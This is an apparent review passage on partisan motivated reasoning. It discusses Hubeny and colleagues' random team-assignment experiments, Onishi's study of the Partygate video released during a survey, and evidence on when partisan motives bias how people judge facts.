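Real partisans differ in both what they know and what they want. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, removed the difference in knowledge by assigning people identities at random. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test that placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

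The researchers separately measured how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accepted statements of either kind. Across two experiments with 1,411 American adults, people accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand. Because people had joined their teams only a few minutes earlier, prior beliefs can't explain this difference.

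Belonging to a side can therefore be enough to bias a judgement. The experiments are weaker evidence about why people hold on to political misperceptions. Most participants presumably had little idea how many Nobel Prizes either country had won, so they could guess in their team's favour without consequence. Some may have just been going along with the game. Others may have started thinking about Spain's achievements because the researchers had just put them on its team, in which case their favourable guesses came from what was on their minds. Participants also judged the statements without seeing a correction or any other evidence they could resist.

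### The Partygate video

Partygate was the scandal over gatherings that British politicians and officials held during COVID-19 restrictions. A video of one gathering came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) uses this timing to study how voters responded to the video.

After the release, independents and even supporters of the governing party rated its handling of COVID-19 lower, felt less warmly towards it and were less likely to say they would vote for it. The opinions of the opposing party's supporters hardly changed, probably because they were already about as low as the scale allowed. Onishi argues that partisans have little room for motivated reasoning when the evidence of serious misconduct is clear and there is no doubt which party is responsible.

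Onishi's study varies the evidence but not the motive. The survey questions stayed the same and nobody could have timed an interview to follow the video, so the people interviewed before and after it should be broadly comparable. The governing party's supporters presumably still wanted the scandal to go away. Their views shifted anyway, which shows that such a wish has limited influence, but they may have shifted less than they should have. Opponents can't serve as a benchmark because their views had no room to shift. The response may reflect several days of news coverage and criticism as well as the video.

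### When motives appear to operate

Motives have the clearest effects on people who have a side to defend, either because they have to write an argument or because someone has just insulted their position or stirred up their dislike of the other party. When people calmly evaluate a proposal or read an article, a party label or an unwelcome conclusion seems to produce little or no motivated bias. This would help explain why Taber and Lodge found so much more polarization than later researchers did. They chose heated arguments and told students they would have to explain the controversy to others.

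Lilley and Wheaton's participants do not fit this pattern, because nobody provoked them or asked them to argue. If their results reflect motives, motives also operate during quiet evaluation, at least when people turn facts into opinions. But this conclusion depends on trusting people's forecasts of their own open-mindedness. Hubeny and colleagues' teams fit more easily, because their participants had almost no evidence to go on, and Thaler's experiment had already shown that people favour their own side when a message should give them no information.

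Clear evidence can evidently overcome partisan loyalty, as it did after the Partygate video. Kim found no more partisan bias with weak evidence than with strong, but varied the strength of the evidence only in the calm experiment. The hostile experiment used versions of the strong articles, so we do not know whether hostility increases bias more when the evidence is weak.

In Kim's experiment, hostility cut the effect of uncongenial information from six points to three. People still moved in the right direction on average, unlike in the backfire that Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010. But many real corrections reach people in the middle of a quarrel, so a fact-check tested without one may seem about twice as effective as it would be outside the laboratory.

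Little and Nunnari suspect that the people most prone to motivated reasoning are politicians, activists and others who argue about politics for much of the day. Neither of their studies tested this, because all the participants were ordinary members of an online panel. If they are right, politicians who keep repeating a false claim after a correction may often have persuaded themselves of it, and ordinary partisans who trust them could be misled without much motivated reasoning of their own.
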